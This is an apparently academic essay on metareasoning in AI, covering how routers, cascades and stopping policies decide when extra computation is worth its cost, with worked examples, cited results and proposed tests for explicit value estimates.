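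A small change to the problem can rule out a simple exact solution. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) study a router that decides which of several models should answer a question. The router starts with a rough estimate of how well each model would do and can use computation to get a better one, for example by having a model write the first 20 tokens of its reasoning. Getting a better estimate corresponds to opening a box, but the router may also choose a model without doing so, which corresponds to taking a box unopened. This option makes finding the best policy NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Fisch and colleagues use an approximation that simulates several plans and recalculates the reservation values as results come in.

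The researchers compared the router with a simple heuristic that requests better estimates wherever the rough scores are nearly tied. They measured the reward lost by choosing the wrong model plus the fees for the estimates. On mathematics problems with two models, the methods tied at 0.105. The router did somewhat better on factual questions that could draw on document searches (0.118 against 0.128) and barely better with more than 100 models (0.386 against 0.389). However, the researchers gave the heuristic the same total number of better estimates that the router had requested. The close results therefore show that a system can often use a simple cue to decide where to spend its computation, but the comparison does not test whether it can use the cue to decide how much to spend.

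### When a cheap model should ask for help

In a cascade, a cheap model handles every input first and passes some of them to a costlier model. The usual rule is to pass an input on when the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, compared this rule with the best possible one. If $p_1(x)$ is the probability that the cheap model answers input $x$ correctly, and $p_2(x)$ the probability that the costly one does, the best rule passes the input on when

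$$p_2(x)-p_1(x)>c$$

Here $c$ is the gain in accuracy needed to justify using the model that requires more computation. The left side is the expected gain from that extra computation, so the rule is the comparison central to explicit metareasoning. A confidence threshold uses only $p_1$.

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a fixed confidence threshold is the best possible rule if ranking inputs by $p_1$ puts them in the same order as ranking them by $p_1-p_2$. The simplest example is a large model that is equally reliable on every input. If it is right 95 percent of the time and the penalty for using it is 0.10, the best rule is to send it every input on which the small model's confidence is below 0.85. If the penalty doubles, the threshold drops to 0.75. A fixed threshold is still best when the large model does worse on hard inputs, as long as its advantage over the small model grows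 as the small model's confidence falls.

A confidence threshold fails when the advantage of the second model, which uses more computation, depends on something other than the first model's confidence. For example, the second model may be a specialist. Suppose the first model is 50 percent confident about a picture of a dog and about a picture of a ship, and the second is excellent on dogs but poor on ships. Only the dog picture is worth passing on, but a threshold treats both pictures alike. Random label errors cause a similar problem, because both models do no better than chance on the affected inputs and the extra computation is wasted. Confidence can also mislead if the inputs differ from those in training.

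The researchers tested the specialist case on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The low-compute model had trained on every category. The high-compute model had trained on all the dog pictures, which span 119 categories, and on a varying share of the rest. When it had trained on all the other pictures too, a rule that used both models' confidence did little better than one that used only the low-compute model's. When it had trained on only 2 or 4 percent of them, the gain was large. This comparison ran the high-compute model on every picture, so it measures what a better rule could achieve but saves no computation.

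As a practical alternative, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the costly model's advantage from the cheap model's output, which is a learned value comparison in the terms used here. The network uses the probabilities that the cheap model assigns to all the categories, not just the highest one, so it can learn that a picture the cheap model is unsure about is probably a dog. It beat the confidence threshold in the specialist case. It also beat it on another collection, CIFAR-100, when the researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories. There it learned not to pass on pictures about which the cheap model was extremely unsure, which are exactly those that a confidence threshold passes on first. It also helped when some categories were much rarer in training than in the test.

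The learned rule had little or no advantage over a fixed confidence threshold when the compute-heavy model was a generalist and the data was clean. It can't improve on the threshold if that model's errors are unpredictable, and it can do worse. When the specialist had seen 8 percent of the non-dog pictures, one version of the network, despite being very small, fitted its training data closely but failed on new pictures.

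Recent cascades of language models give equally mixed results. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found no detectable difference between a learned rule for passing prompts to a larger model and a rule based on the small model's top probability. On 1,218 test prompts, the uncertainty intervals ruled out an accuracy difference of more than half a percentage point in either direction. There was also little to learn, because one model was right and the other wrong on only a few prompts.

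Even where confidence would be the right cue in principle, a model's reported confidence may be a poor measure of its chance of being right. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that score educational assessments and use the small model's stated confidence to decide when to hand over to a large model. With Claude models, the cascade cost 76 percent less than using the large model throughout. With Gemini models, the small model's confidence was uninformative, and the cascade did reliably worse than the large model alone. *System Switch* (2026) found that handing off the least confident decisions worked better than handing off random ones only for models with informative confidence. The two most accurate models without task-specific training weren't among them, so a model can be good at a task without being good at judging which of its answers are wrong.

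*Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that no confidence threshold can separate the inputs on which a model is confidently wrong from those that are truly easy. It proposes using past data to build a set of plausible answers for each input, and accepting the small model's answer only if the set contains just one. This rule still depends on a single cue, but one with a statistical guarantee on its errors.

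### Writing a solved policy as a few rules

The thresholds so far come from problems simple enough to analyze on paper. For larger problems, a computer can sometimes solve the whole metalevel decision process and then look for a short description of the solution. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) did this in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* for a planning game in which a monkey climbs a tree and collects the rewards along its path. The rewards are hidden, and the player can reveal any of them for a fee of 1 each before the monkey sets off. The researchers count more than 16 million possible belief states for the 12 hidden rewards.

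The researchers calculated the best policy for three versions of the game and recorded examples of its choices. A program then searched for a short logical formula that reproduced them, using a vocabulary of about 14,000 conditions. If it found no good formula, it dropped the examples hardest to describe and tried again. It accepted a formula that earned at least about 70 percent of the best policy's score. The researchers turned the results into flowcharts.

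| Version of the game | Short rule | Score of the rule | Score of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rewards at the end of the path | Reveal final rewards until one is 48, the maximum, then stop | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| Largest rewards at the start | Reveal all the first rewards, then stop | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Same range of rewards everywhere | Follow the most promising path to a 10, look beyond it, and go back to searching if a better path exists | 7.03 | 9.33 |

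In the version with the largest rewards at the end, the rule achieves 98 percent of the best score. It works much like Weitzman's rule, since finding a 48 leaves little to gain from looking further. People could also follow the rule. Players who had the flowchart had a median expected score of 36.80, compared with 33.25 for those without it.

When no part of the tree matters more than the rest, the rule is longer and still loses a quarter of the score. The best next step then depends on how several partly explored paths compare, and a few yes-or-no questions don't capture that well. The researchers also supplied the rule's vocabulary, such as the condition that the last reward was the maximum. A network would have to learn such features for itself, and these experiments don't show how easily it would.

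### What makes a threshold optimal

In each of these problems, a single cue is enough if it separates the states in which the system should continue from those in which it should stop. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the continuation value in state $s$ minus the value of stopping there. A threshold $\theta$ on a cue $q$ is optimal if

$$\Delta(s)>0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad q(s)<\theta$$

The cue only has to indicate whether $\Delta$ is positive, not how large it is. In the sampling problem, the size of the difference between successes and failures is enough because nothing else about the past matters. With identical boxes, the best reward so far is enough because the next box is always the same gamble. In a cascade, confidence is enough when the second model helps most where the first is least sure.

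The threshold also depends on the penalty for computation and the statistics of the problem, which someone must know or learn beforehand. If the penalty changes, the same cue usually still works with a new threshold. If the value of continuing depends on something the cue leaves out, such as whether a specialist is accurate on ships, no threshold on that cue is optimal, and the system needs another input.

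## Where do difficulty cues and confidence thresholds fail?

Many systems use difficulty as a cue for dividing computation among problems, giving harder ones more attempts or more tokens. This is sensible only if the benefit of further work rises with difficulty, but some problems are so hard that extra work achieves nothing.

### Hard but hopeless problems

Suppose a language model makes a set number of independent attempts at a problem and needs only one of them to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first $b$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^b$. One more attempt helps only if they have all failed and it succeeds, so its average gain over many runs is

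$$\Delta(p,b)=p(1-p)^b$$

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues used this formula in *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) to divide attempts among programming and mathematics problems. The table applies it to a hard, a moderate and an easy problem.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that four attempts all fail | Gain from a fifth attempt | Gain from a fiftieth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.0096 | 0.0061 |
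| 0.2 | 0.410 | 0.0819 | 0.000004 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | practically 0 |

The gain from a fifth attempt is more than eight times as large on the moderate problem as on the hard one, and almost nothing on the easy one. The gain is largest at $p=1/(b+1)$ and falls on either side. This peak is at $p=0.2$ for a fifth attempt ($b=4$) and at $p=0.02$ for a fiftieth ($b=49$), by which point another attempt helps much only on the hard problem.

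If each attempt deducts 0.02 points, a fifth attempt is worth making only on the moderate problem. A single difficulty threshold can't select only that problem, because it lies between the easy and hard ones. Two thresholds could exclude problems that are too easy or too hard, but both would have to change with the deduction per attempt and the number of attempts already made.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among problems and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. One such rule gives every problem enough attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that takes 2 attempts when $p$ is 0.9, 14 when it is 0.2 and 299 when it is 0.01.

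Bae compared several of these rules with the best possible fixed division of attempts, at an average of 16 per problem. The rules used each problem's true success rate, which no real system would have. On school mathematics that a Llama model solved 77 percent of the time, the 95 percent rule achieved 93 percent of the possible improvement over equal shares. On competition problems that a small Pythia model solved 1.3 percent of the time, it achieved none of the possible 8.4-point improvement. A cruder rule with three tiers of difficulty did worse than equal shares on those problems. Since the rules used exact measures of difficulty, the mistake was to assume that harder problems should get more attempts.

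If the system can check each answer, it can decide after every failure which problem to try next. Bae notes that a simple score is then optimal again, as long as attempts are independent and use equal compute, and the checker is reliable and uses none. The system should try the unsolved problem with the highest estimated chance of success. Each failure lowers that estimate, so the system gradually moves away from problems it can't solve.

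Without a checker, a network that budgets its own computation has to recognize hopeless problems in advance, and small errors in its estimates matter. In the programming test by Damani and colleagues, the model failed every attempt at half of the problems. If a predictor puts the chance of success on such a problem at 1 percent instead of zero, the problem can receive a large budget, because after many attempts at the other problems, further attempts at this one appear to offer the largest gain. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a cue that may help. A small model's responses to problems it couldn't solve were often malformed and varied little, so a method that favoured problems with varied responses spent more on the solvable ones.

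Whether difficulty is a good guide to allocating computation also depends on the kind of task. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen et al., 2026) measured how much better a costly group of systems did than a cheap group on each task, and correlated this gain with the task's difficulty. On 300 software repair tasks, the rank correlation was −0.78, meaning that the gain tended to be smaller on harder tasks. It was still −0.49 after excluding the 76 tasks that no system solved. The correlation was −0.38 on a set of repairs to database code and near zero on database queries and financial questions. On competition mathematics it was +0.26, and sending the hardest problems to the costly systems worked best. Because the study compared different systems, these results measure the benefit of using a better system, not of letting the same system work longer.

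Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, found that extra computation within a single network helped most on questions of middling difficulty. Their model answers multiple-choice questions by passing each one through the same 24 layers up to eight times. They judged difficulty by how many of three other models answered correctly. Between the first loop and the eighth, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on questions that all three models got right, 25.1 on those two got right, 19.1 on those one got right and 6.0 on those none got right.

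### Equal confidence, different prospects

The value of further reasoning depends on how it would change the current answer, which confidence in that answer doesn't measure. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proved that a fixed confidence threshold can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even if the system knows exactly how likely its current answer is to be right.

Their proof constructs a model that is equally likely to be in a good state or a bad one. In both, its current answer is right with the same small probability $\varepsilon$, so stopping is worth $\varepsilon$. In the good state, one more step makes the answer certainly right, and continuing is worth $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the price of a step. In the bad state, continuing takes $M$ steps and ends in a wrong answer, so it is worth $-\lambda M$. The best policy continues in the good state and stops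 in the bad one, and its average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$$

A confidence threshold must make the same choice in both states, because confidence is $\varepsilon$ in both. It scores $\varepsilon$ if it stops in both states and $(1-\lambda-\lambda M)/2$ if it continues in both. When $M$ is large enough that stopping scores higher, the best policy scores $(1-\lambda)/(2\varepsilon)+1/2$ times as much as the best threshold, and this ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

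Suppose each step uses a thousand tokens and deducts 0.05 points, as in the ticket example, and the current answer has a 10 percent chance of being right. Continuing in the bad state wastes 20,000 tokens. The best policy scores 0.525 on average. Stopping in both states scores 0.10 and continuing in both scores −0.025, so a threshold can score at most 0.10. If the current answer has only a 1 percent chance of being right, the best policy scores 0.48 and the best threshold 0.01, a ratio of 48. But the loss in points can never exceed 0.5 in this construction, because stopping is the right choice half the time.

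Adding a second crude cue, the number of tokens used, can recover much of the lost score. Suppose the model can abandon the bad line of reasoning after a thousand tokens and still give its original answer. A rule that stops when confidence is high or after a thousand tokens, whichever comes first, then scores 0.95 in the good state and 0.05 in the bad one. Its average is 0.50, close to the best possible 0.525.

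Predicting whether the final answer will be right is not enough to decide when to stop either, though developers often train probes to do it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) describes two chains of reasoning that each have a 50 percent chance of ending in the right answer. In the first, the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, so the model should stop. In the second, that chance is 25 percent, so the model should continue unless the penalty for using the remaining tokens is too large. The value of continuing to the end is the probability that the final answer will be right, minus the probability that the current answer is right, minus that penalty.

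They also produced such a gap deliberately. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that announced a mistake and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32 percent of the time when made to answer immediately, but 94 percent of the time when allowed to continue, almost exactly as often as without the sentence. The insertion made continuing much more valuable but would hardly have changed a perfect forecast of the final result.

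Better stopping may still do little for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues simulated an ideal rule that used the right answers to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 for a larger one, while using 39 percent fewer tokens. In models like these, a good stopping rule mainly saves computation.

### A remedy that reports no values

Ehab and colleagues followed their theorem with a learned stopping policy. They had a reasoning model work through about 40,000 competition problems. After every paragraph of reasoning, they branched off a copy, made it answer at once and graded the answer. This gives every possible stopping point $i$ a known reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the price of the tokens so far. The policy learns a probability $\pi_i$ of stopping at each point. Its expected reward from that point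 onward is

$$R_i=\pi_i\,r_i+(1-\pi_i)\,R_{i+1}$$

Raising $\pi_i$ improves this reward exactly when $r_i$ is larger than $R_{i+1}$, that is, when stopping is worth more than continuing under the current policy. Training therefore compares the two values at every paragraph of every example, but the trained policy does not make this comparison when it runs. It consists of a single linear output, which converts a weighted sum of the model's last internal state into a probability of stopping, and a lightly retrained copy of the model's last two layers. The reasoning model stays unchanged. The penalty on computation affects only training, so the researchers trained a separate policy for each penalty.

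The table compares the policy trained at 0.05 points per thousand tokens with a classifier that predicts whether the current answer is right and stops the reasoning when its score passes a threshold. It shows accuracy and average reasoning tokens for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier's threshold is 0.7, the lowest tested.

| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) | Olympiad-style problems (AIME) |
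|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens |
| Correctness classifier | 85.9%, 632 tokens | 76.9%, 2,247 tokens | 40.8%, 8,374 tokens |
| Learned stopping policy | 88.0%, 496 tokens | 80.1%, 1,593 tokens | 41.2%, 6,412 tokens |

The policy was more accurate than the classifier on all three sets and used fewer tokens. Higher thresholds made the classifier more accurate but saved fewer tokens. The policy and the classifier had the same architecture and input, so the policy's advantage must come from how the researchers trained and applied it.

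On AIME the policy lost almost 7 points of accuracy. It still scored higher on its own objective, because the saved tokens added 0.17 per problem and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.07. Someone who values accuracy more would choose a policy trained with a smaller token penalty. With no penalty, the policy lost about 1 point of accuracy on AIME and saved only 7 percent of the tokens.

Other models lost more accuracy when the policy shortened their reasoning. DRPO-7B is a version of the same DeepSeek model that other researchers had already trained to be brief. With a penalty of 0.1 points per thousand tokens, the policy cut its AIME reasoning by more than half, but accuracy fell from 44.4 to 36.9 percent. With the same penalty, GPT-OSS-20B used 35 percent fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 89.4 percent. On school mathematics with GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method that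 uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient did slightly better than the policy.

The accuracy gain on MATH-500 comes largely from how the researchers tested the model. They made it give its final answer without further reasoning, but the DeepSeek model often finishes its work while writing the answer. When they allowed this, its accuracy without the policy rose from 77.4 to 91.8 percent, while its accuracy with the policy was 88.3 percent. The policy's gain of 2.7 points therefore became a loss of 3.5, though the model still wrote 44 percent fewer tokens in total with the policy.

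The theorem only rules out deciding by the current chance of being right. It doesn't show that a good controller must compare values, even though the best policy stops exactly when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. The remedy was to train a function of the whole internal state on the rewards of stopping at different points, and its output is neither the value of stopping nor the value of continuing. The failure of single cues therefore doesn't prove that a network needs explicit metareasoning. The retrained layers might still compute something like a value internally, but we can't tell from the stopping probability alone.

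### Confidence that rises on wrong answers

On average, a model's confidence in its current answer indicates how much it would gain from further reasoning. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, interrupted a Nemotron model at many points in 480 attempts at competition problems and measured the probability it assigned to its current answer. The higher that probability, the less further reasoning improved accuracy. But a stopping rule based on confidence can still perform poorly on a different kind of task. On the programming test HumanEval, an existing rule of this kind, DEER, cut the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-4B, from 93.3 to 50.8 percent.

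Confidence can also change because the model has reasoned for longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this happens when a model commits to an initial guess. The text it writes afterwards tends to support that guess, so its stated confidence rises while its chance of being right stays the same. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on statements about climate science rose from 6 to 21.3 percent as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. When confidence rises in this way, reaching a confidence threshold partly reflects how long the model has reasoned.

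The looped model of Gan and colleagues has the same problem, although it writes no reasoning. Between the first and eighth loops, its mean confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones. About 89 percent of its answers had settled by the fourth loop, but confidence continued to rise. Wrong answers that never changed ended with a mean confidence of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for right answers that the model reached by revising an earlier one, so a confidence threshold would tend to accept a persistent mistake sooner than a successful correction.

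Gan and colleagues simulated several stopping rules on about 10,000 questions.

| Rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always four loops | 4.0 | 71.6% |
| Always five loops | 5.0 | 71.9% |
| Stop when confidence reaches 0.9 | 4.8 | 70.9% |
| Stop when the answer has been the same for four loops | 4.8 | 71.8% |
| Stop when the exit gate's total probability reaches one half | 4.5 | 72.0% |
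| Always eight loops | 8.0 | 72.0% |

Neither the confidence rule nor the stable-answer rule beat a fixed number of loops at any setting. The exit gate did, but only by a few tenths of a point. This gate is a linear layer from the original looped model that computes a stopping probability from the internal state after each loop. So a single number can be enough to decide when to stop, even where confidence isn't, if it uses more of what the network has computed.

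How confidence changes over time may also contain information that its current level lacks. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), Hosseini and colleagues observed that reasoning that ends correctly often reaches high confidence early, whereas failed reasoning tends to be long and its confidence less reliable. Their stopping rule uses these patterns and needs no training. It used 25 to 50 percent fewer tokens than full reasoning and balanced accuracy against token use better than earlier stopping methods.

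### When a third option changes the order

When a system chooses between two computations, the better choice can depend on an option that neither computation evaluates. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, and the second either 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value. The system can learn the exact value of the first or second option, and each of these computations subtracts 0.2 from its score. The table shows the expected score for each possible first step if the system acts optimally afterwards.

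| Value of the third option | Stop now | Check the first option | Check the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

When the third option is worth 0, the system should check the first option. Checking the second is less useful because even its worse value, 0.25, is higher than the expected value of either alternative, so the result alone can't change the choice. When the third option is worth 1, it is better to check the second option first, because the system can fall back on the third if the second turns out to be worth 0.25. The first two options are the same in both cases.

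This rules out any method that scores each computation using only the option it investigates and then runs the one with the highest score, because such a method would rank the two checks in the same order whatever the third option was worth. Weitzman's reservation values are scores of this kind. They are optimal in Pandora's problem because the agent must open a box before taking its reward, but here the system may choose an option without checking it.

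The example doesn't rule out a fixed rule that takes the third option into account. Working through the other cases gives a simple rule for the opening move, which is to check the first option if the third is worth less than 0.4, check the second if the third is worth between 0.4 and 1.35, and otherwise take the third immediately. Hay and colleagues also proved that, in any state, the system should continue if the value of a known alternative falls within a single interval and stop if it falls outside. A network could learn such rules from examples without calculating any of the values in the table, as long as its inputs include the value of the third option.

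## How could one tell a value estimate from a learned stopping habit?

A learned stopping policy outputs a probability of stopping and no values. But under one common kind of training, one can calculate the difference in value between stopping and continuing from that probability. Estimating values and following a learned habit may therefore be less distinct than they seem.

### Reading a value off a probability

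Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which for a language model is usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a constant $\tau$, called the temperature, multiplied by a measure of how much the network's probabilities differ from the reference's. If the reference gives every option the same probability, the penalty favours randomness, and researchers call the training entropy-regularised.

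Let $p$ be the probability of stopping in some state and $p_0$ the reference policy's probability of stopping there. $Q_{\text{stop}}$ and $Q_{\text{go}}$ are the values of stopping and continuing. The best policy chooses $p$ to maximize

$$p\,Q_{\text{stop}}+(1-p)\,Q_{\text{go}}-\tau\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

At the maximum the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives

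$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{Q_{\text{stop}}-Q_{\text{go}}}{\tau}+\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The left side is the log-odds of stopping. If the reference stops half the time, the last term is zero, and the log-odds equal the difference between the two values divided by the temperature.

In the ticket example, the learned policy continued with probability 0.9, so its log-odds of stopping are log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. With a temperature of 0.07 and an even reference, this implies that stopping is worth about 0.15 less than continuing. The explicit calculation gave the same difference, with values of 0.60 for stopping and 0.75 for continuing. But the probability depends only on the difference, so it would be the same if the values were 0.10 and 0.25.

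The calculation requires knowing the temperature and the reference. If the temperature were 0.14, the same probability would imply a difference of 0.31. If the reference already stopped only one time in ten, the two options would be equally good. Training must also have reached the optimum, because the numbers calculated from a half-trained network's probabilities needn't match any real values.

The connection extends to learning. Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that, with this kind of penalty, the Q-learning update is a policy-gradient update plus a correction to the estimated value of the state. They offer this as a partial explanation of why Q-learning works even though its value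 predictions are often very inaccurate. So a module that nominally predicts values may be working as a policy. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) used a single model to represent both the policy and the values of states in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that act as agents. It compared the probabilities that a trained model and its reference model give to the same action. At the optimum, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, multiplied by the temperature, equals the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average. The paper used the ratio to pick the best of eight attempts, predict failures and find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. The ratio did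 better than confidence-based scores and separately trained reward models. The method works poorly if the reference model is too close to the trained model or too far from it. The tests covered ordinary actions, not decisions to stop thinking.

Without the penalty, the best policy always chooses the better option, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 0.50, so its output does not show the size of the difference. In a similar dispute among psychologists about the brain, Hayden and Niv argue that the tendencies learned by policy gradients cannot be read as values. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that such methods still use value during learning, because the rewards determine the size and direction of each adjustment. Both claims can be true, because a rule that uses value only during learning is amortized.

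### What the switching price reveals

Even a policy that never randomizes can reveal the size of a value if it works under many different penalties. Suppose the ticket model can write only one more block of a thousand tokens, which would raise its expected score by 0.20 before the penalty is subtracted. A policy tuned to a penalty of 0.05 only has to detect that the gain is more than 0.05, so it could treat gains of 0.06 and 0.50 the same way. Its decision therefore reveals the sign of the value of computation but not its size. Ehab and colleagues trained each of their policies with its own fixed penalty, so all of them were of this kind.

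Suppose a policy receives the penalty for further computation as an input and makes the best choice at every penalty. If the gain from continuing is 0.20, the policy continues when the penalty is below 0.20 and stops when it is above. An observer who can query the policy at different penalties can find this switching point, and therefore the gain, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the penalty lies between 0 and 1, ten queries locate the gain to within 0.001.

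When several steps are useful only together, the switching price is the highest average gain per step that any plan offers:

$$\lambda^*(s)=\max_{\text{plans}}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps}]}$$

For example, if two thousand tokens together add 0.20 and the first thousand alone add nothing, the policy switches from continuing to stopping at a penalty of 0.10 per thousand tokens. Each state has only one switching point, because every plan to continue uses at least one step and so becomes less attractive as the penalty rises.

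*NeurWIN* (Nakhleh, Ganji and colleagues, 2021) proved a related result for scheduling problems, in which a controller decides which of several changing projects to work on. A project's Whittle index is the charge at which working on it and leaving it alone are equally good. The network outputs one number for the project's current state, and the controller works on the project if that number is at least as large as the charge. If the advantage of working always falls as the charge rises, a network that controls the project nearly optimally across the relevant charges must output something close to the Whittle index. The network has to produce this number because the comparison with the charge happens outside it. A network that receives the charge as an input and outputs only a decision does not have to produce such a number.

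*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar switch to prove that a predictive model of the environment can be recovered from any agent that handles enough different goals. Suppose an action, such as trying a stiff door handle, works 70 percent of the time. The agent can reach its goal by finishing ten tries with either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$, and its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. When $r$ is 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65 percent, so a good agent commits to that. When $r$ is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 62 percent, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the action works between about 64 and 74 percent of the time, and longer series of tries give a more precise answer.

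Here $r$ has the same role as the price of computation. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities, much as a policy for a single price reveals only a sign. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that randomize and to partially observable environments.

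### Recoverable information and used information

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The same objection applies to the price argument. A table could list a decision for every state and price, with "continue" at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and "stop" at 0.25 and 0.30 in the row for the ticket problem. A reader can infer from that row that the gain is between 0.15 and 0.25, but a device that looks up one cell at a time never uses the gain.

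A real network can't store a separate table entry for every problem. It could cover all the cases compactly by estimating the gain from further computation once and comparing that estimate with the current penalty for computing. An internal estimate is therefore plausible in a network that stops correctly under many different penalties, but stopping correctly doesn't prove that the network has one.

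The same gap appears when researchers probe a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a network they trained to count the objects in an image. They swapped some of its activations between runs on two images with different numbers of objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's position with more than 90 percent accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but a swap could change the answer from one to two.

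Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a Gemma model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how heavily the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. A probe that predicts the value of computation could likewise be accurate without showing what makes the network stop.

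### What explicit metareasoning would require

To count as explicit metareasoning, a network's decision to stop or continue must depend on a comparison between two internal quantities, one that tracks the expected improvement and one that tracks the cost. Altering either quantity must change the decision as the comparison predicts. In the ticket example, the improvement is 0.20 and the cost is 0.05. If researchers lower the improvement to 0.03 inside the network, the model should stop. If they instead raise the cost to 0.25, it should also stop, unless they raise the improvement to 0.30 as well.

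A test for a value estimate needs more than a single quantity that tracks the difference between benefit and cost and affects the decision to stop. In a network at the optimum of entropy-regularised training, the log-odds of stopping already track this difference, and altering them changes the decision by definition. Every optimal stopping policy would therefore pass such a test, including one that never represents benefit and cost separately.

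The benefit variable must also track improvement rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as low confidence. Researchers can check this with pairs of problems on which the model is equally confident but further computation should improve one answer more than the other, like the good and bad states in the proof by Ehab and colleagues.

A learned value comparison could meet all of these conditions if it keeps benefit and cost separate. The fully explicit design differs in how it produces its estimate. In the ticket example, it computes the improvement of 0.20 by predicting that further reasoning will move the probability of answer A to either 0.9 or 0.3. If researchers change those predictions to 0.65 and 0.55, the estimated improvement should fall to zero. A module that estimates the improvement in one pass need not contain these predictions.

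### A test from animal learning

Researchers often can't alter a network's activations, or don't know which ones to alter. Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, and one solution is outcome devaluation. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces its use as a test for habits to work by Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical version. An animal learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and return the animal to the levers.

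Neither lever delivers food during the test, so the animal can't learn from experience that one of them has become less useful. If it still presses that lever less than the other, it must be using knowledge of what the lever produces, whereas an animal that presses both equally is acting from habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* devalued a flavour by letting mice fill up on it for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour.

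Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, explain that behaviour usually starts as goal-directed and can become habitual with long training. They also describe a test called contingency degradation, in which food becomes equally available whether or not the animal presses a lever. An animal that acts on knowledge of consequences then presses the lever less.

### Four tests for a network

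Researchers can use a similar approach to test how a network budgets its computation. They change something that affects the value of computation, add a description of the change to the input, and observe the network's next decision without retraining or feedback.

The simplest test is to change the price. For example, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 per thousand tokens should make the ticket model stop at once. Researchers can also change the stakes. If a right answer earns 10 points instead of 1, the expected improvement rises from 0.20 to 2, and continuing is worthwhile even at the higher price. If the stakes and the price both rise tenfold, the decision should stay the same.

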